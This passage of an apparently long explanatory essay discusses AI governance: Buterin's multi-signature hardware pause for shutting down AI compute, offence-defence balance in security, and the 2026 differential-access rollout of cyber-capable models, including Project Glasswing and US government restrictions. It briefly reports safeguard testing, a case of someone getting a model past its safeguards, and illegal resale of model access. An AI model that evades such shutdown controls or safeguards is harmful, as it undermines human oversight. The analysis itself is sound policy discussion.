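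| Signatures needed | Needless shutdown in a given year | Shutdown in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 94% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 1 of 3 | less than 0.001% | 22% |

Buterin's choice to require signatures from all three bodies is the best option for stopping dangerous AI, but it also lets any one body stop everything. That body could demand a great deal in return for its signature, especially once hospitals and power companies depend on AI. Requiring only two signatures would reduce this danger but make the system less reliable at stopping dangerous AI.

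Under the all-or-nothing rule, a shutdown would also stop the large computers that defenders use. They could still install air filters, but they would lose much of the AI help that d/acc relies on. A country that cheated could also gain a large lead. If the other countries cut their combined computing power to 1% of the world's original total while one country secretly kept 3%, that country would have three times as much as the rest combined.

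A critic quoted by Coinlive called the pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin replied that it would still be easier than other kinds of pause, because the hardware would enforce it and people would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period begins. Deciding early helps during a crisis, but governments would have to agree to the lock while the danger still seems distant.

The public may be more willing than governments to delay advanced AI. In nine of Buterin's online polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly by any one group. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to dislike central authority. But a national poll that josefely (2026) cites in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, so the wish to slow AI goes well beyond those followers.

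### Where attack may stay easier

Some dangers may never have a good defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that because threats don't deter every attacker, people have to defend against each offensive technology separately. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that if the AI abilities that spread strongly favour attack, defence may be infeasible even when defenders have more advanced models.

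Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and are trivial to make once somebody knows how. He thinks the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that. In the earlier invented example, a million people held a dangerous technology, and a defence that stopped 99% of attempts still left a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe. To cut the risk to 0.1%, it would have to stop 99.99%. Few real defences are that good, so some research restrictions would probably still be necessary.

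*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a computer security breach is very sensitive to how fast defenders detect intruders compared with how fast intruders get through. Suppose an intruder has to pass ten defences, and defenders detect intruders at an average rate of once in the time it takes to pass one defence. The chance of passing all ten unnoticed is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so 10,000 attempts have a 36% chance of at least one success. That chance rises to 97% if the detection rate is 20% lower, and falls to 6% if it is 20% higher. Defenders can also slow intruders down by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions, which any bank can do without a central authority.

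Criminals can also use tools that find software flaws, including the systems from DARPA's challenge. Defenders have one advantage because they can test a product before they release it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that if the tests show too much risk, defenders can leave out a feature or keep a system offline. This doesn't help much with software that millions of people already use. AI companies have therefore begun giving some powerful models to selected defenders first, although that makes the companies gatekeepers.

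AI might even weaken defences that d/acc relies on. In October 2026, Buterin warned that AI could undermine the cryptography that protects private messages and digital money, according to *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026).

Nielsen also doubts that open-source tools spread control as widely as Buterin hopes. Anyone may change an open-source web browser, but very few people have the skill, and even fewer have the time. A superintelligent AI might rewrite the browser on request, but he thinks even describing exactly what one wants is a difficult skill. People who can't check a security tool or an air tester themselves still have to trust whoever made it.

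## What happened when powerful AI was given to defenders first?

In 2026 two AI companies gave selected defenders early access to models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is the clearest test so far of whether such a head start works. The defenders found a huge number of flaws and fixed many of them, but AI-assisted attacks still rose in the autumn. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the head start.

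### The idea of a head start

Differential access means giving defenders a powerful capability earlier or more fully than others. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, coined the term in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* offers AI companies three approaches, which get stricter as the capability gets more dangerous:

- Promote Access: the company opens a lower-risk tool to everyone and encourages important defenders to adopt it.
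- Manage Access: the company controls who gets a medium-risk tool and puts certain defenders first.
- Deny by Default: the company refuses most people a high-risk tool. Some defenders still get it, because attackers may soon have something similar.

Giving defenders access first avoids one difficulty with steering technology, which is deciding whether a tool that finds software flaws is protective or dangerous when it can be either. It does require someone to decide who counts as a defender.

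The value of a head start depends on the length of Toner's adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or by foreseeing the capability sooner, and foreseeing it doesn't require restricting anyone. The buffer can also shrink without warning if, as Toner points out, somebody discovers a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

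### From April to October

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic expected similar abilities to reach less careful people before long. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage.

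OpenAI let in more people. Its trusted-access programme offers verified defenders stronger models in tiers, which OpenAI calls "controlled acceleration", according to a Lawfare article by the researchers behind the IAPS report. Shortly after Mythos Preview, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested the new model was as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

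On June 2 Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The part of the buffer that Anthropic controlled had lasted nine weeks. Anthropic later said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a method that broadly defeated them. The safeguards may have improved in the days before the release, or the earlier statement may have been more cautious than it needed to be.

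In October Anthropic replaced the invitation system with three tiers of access for which security professionals can apply.

The Chinese company Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. Moonshot couldn't give defenders more access than anyone else, because the maker of a downloadable model can't check who is using it. The removal probably eliminated only part of the danger, because much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. It also makes the model a little less useful to defenders, and anyone who downloads the model can try to teach it the missing material.

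### Finding flaws became easier than fixing them

After one month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Axios that it had found 75 with the Anthropic and OpenAI models, compared with its usual five to ten a month.

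Open-source software was harder to protect. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects that anyone may use for free, and by May 22 the results were:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

(Some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had checked them, so the 530 include a few that might turn out to be minor.)

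Anthropic expected almost 3,900 flaws on the full list to prove serious. At a rate of 75 fixes every six and a half weeks, the time since the April launch, maintainers would have needed more than six years to fix them all. That estimate is too pessimistic, because Anthropic had only recently reported many of the flaws and some maintainers fix things without announcing it. Still, there were too few people to do the work. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

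Most of Anthropic's funding went to the easier part of securing software. It gave $100 million in usage credits, compared with $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write fixes, but someone who knows the software still has to check that a fix doesn't break anything.

Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, so much of the defensive work didn't depend on restricted access.

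By autumn, developers were fixing flaws faster. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. That figure includes minor flaws and doesn't measure how many people installed the updates. A published fix can increase the danger for people who haven't installed it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was.

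### How large was the jump?

Some security experts doubted that Mythos Preview was special. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that one of them, Bruce Schneier, called the announcement a marketing stunt. The question matters, according to the post, because Anthropic's reason for restricting the model would no longer hold if older models could do largely the same things.

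Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and gave a mixed answer. Its researchers combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has already found. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on these tests, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the disagreement about Mythos arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much closer to GPT-5.5 than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests, also called the model "a step up over previous frontier models".

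The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The result least favourable to Anthropic came from curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

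This split helps the case for restricting the model. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, which older models already did fairly well, while attackers also have to exploit them. Anthropic was therefore probably withholding more from attackers than from the defenders it left out. Those defenders still lost something, because a model that can show that a flaw is exploitable saves reviewers time on false alarms.

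### The buffer and the autumn attacks

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expected China to need slightly less than a year, if it didn't have such models already. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4, seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. The dates alone don't show whether the buffer for the most advanced skills had ended by then, because the two models may not be equally good at hacking.

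AI-enabled attacks increased before the defenders' head start ended. On November 3, British officials said that AI was uncovering far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It blamed freely available hacking software together with cheap open models and illegal resale of access to closed ones (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

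The NCSC's two November statements are easier to reconcile than they look. It said that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new, whereas Glasswing was mainly looking for flaws that nobody knew about. Attackers seem to have used AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and more cheaply. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates gains little when Microsoft finds a flaw in software due out next year. The Lawfare article had already argued earlier in the year that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for helping the organisations that most need better defences.

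The illegal resale is a more direct problem for differential access. If attackers can buy resold access to closed models, checking the original customers isn't enough. One proposal, published by War on the Rocks, would have the government verify qualified defenders, log what they do with the strongest tools and let auditors inspect the logs.

More warnings came in December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC responded with the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

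### Why the results can't settle the question

Neither the rise in attacks nor the absence of a catastrophe shows whether differential access worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or had given it to nobody.

Comparing break-ins at Glasswing members with those at similar organisations outside the programme would help show whether early access worked, but no such figures are public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious break-ins rose from 10 to 15 a year at members and from 10 to 25 at the other organisations. Early access might then have prevented ten break-ins a year, even though members were worse off than before. If break-ins at the other organisations had also risen to only 15, early access would appear to have made no difference.

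Even with those figures, the comparison would be hard to trust. Anthropic chose its partners because many people rely on them, which also makes them attractive targets. Most of the first group already had excellent security teams. Outsiders benefit too, because they use the software that members have repaired. Companies may also report more AI-assisted attacks only because they have started looking for them.

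The rise began in September, too early for Moonshot's new model to have started it. The general release of Fable 5 in June came before the rise, but so did many other things, including steady improvement in open models and hacking software. Anthropic could have run a fairer test when it added its 150 new partners, by admitting qualified applicants in random order over several months. Researchers could then have compared those who got in early with those still waiting. This would have left some important organisations unprotected for longer, but places were limited, so some applicants had to wait anyway.

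### Who chose the defenders?

Anthropic chose which defenders got access, at least at first. The original partners were mostly large American technology companies. For the June expansion, Anthropic consulted those partners, security companies, open-source maintainers and the US government, and added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications from more than 15 countries. New members had to meet its security requirements. A successful attack on any new member's software could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

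That is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few places. It also gives small countries low priority, because nothing that serves only Iceland could affect 100 million people. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute received access, that Anthropic offered it to the European Union, and that OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own model. Most other governments had no comparable access.

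Early access gave the chosen companies a commercial advantage as well as making them safer, since a security company that has it can offer customers something that a smaller rival can't. Amazon and Google, both launch partners, are also major investors in Anthropic. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly, and leaving out the companies that run much of the internet would have been odd. But no outsider could appeal against its choices. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run this work. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, argue that the companies' schemes are too limited and that the federal government should run its own programme.

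### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

On June 2, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order that the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Parts of the order addressed the shortage of people to fix flaws. It created a clearing house to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools.

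The order also called for a voluntary framework for new models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defends sensitive government systems, would use a classified test to decide which models were powerful enough for the framework to cover. Developers could then give the government a model for up to 30 days before anyone else received it, and officials would help choose the "trusted partners" who got it next. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. According to an article on Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

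Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version with restricted access. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut both models down for everyone on June 12, three days after their launch. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* reports that Anthropic also paused its wider rollout to defenders, so a measure meant to stop attackers also delayed some defenders. The models came back on July 1, according to Lawfare.

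OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. The August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework passed without any published rules, and the administration was still refusing to release them in early November, according to The Information.

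Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for Lawfare. Because the framework is secret, it is unclear which models it covers, who can see it, and whether American companies may still share their models with friendly governments. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had similarly argued that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of approval.

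### Protection or unchecked control?

There is a reasonable case that all this protected the public. A company that earns money from a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is safe to sell, and in June officials with access to secret intelligence apparently thought they had found a hole in Fable 5's safeguards. They may have prevented serious attacks if they were right, but if they were wrong, customers needlessly lost 19 days of access to one company's newest models and waited 12 days for another's. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's first choice of partners can be defended in a similar way, because the company knew about the danger before anyone else did and no public body was ready to pick the defenders.

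But people outside the government can't tell whether the officials were right. Anthropic says somebody had got Fable 5 to identify a few minor flaws that were already known. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, either the officials knew something more or they treated Anthropic differently from its competitors. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February.

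Secret rules would make favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this happened, but nothing in the published order would prevent or reveal it. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

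These officials had much less power than the operators of the surveillance system Bostrom imagined, who could watch every citizen. They could delay a handful of products, but only because so few companies make the most capable models. They had no similar power over Moonshot, so American defenders can lose access to a model while foreign attackers keep using a slightly weaker one.

Anthropic and its critics in Washington agree on more than their dispute suggests. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and open process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Such a law could still keep the technical test secret. The Commerce Department could still have ordered the withdrawal on the evening of June 12, but it would have had to include a reason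 and an expiry date in its letter.
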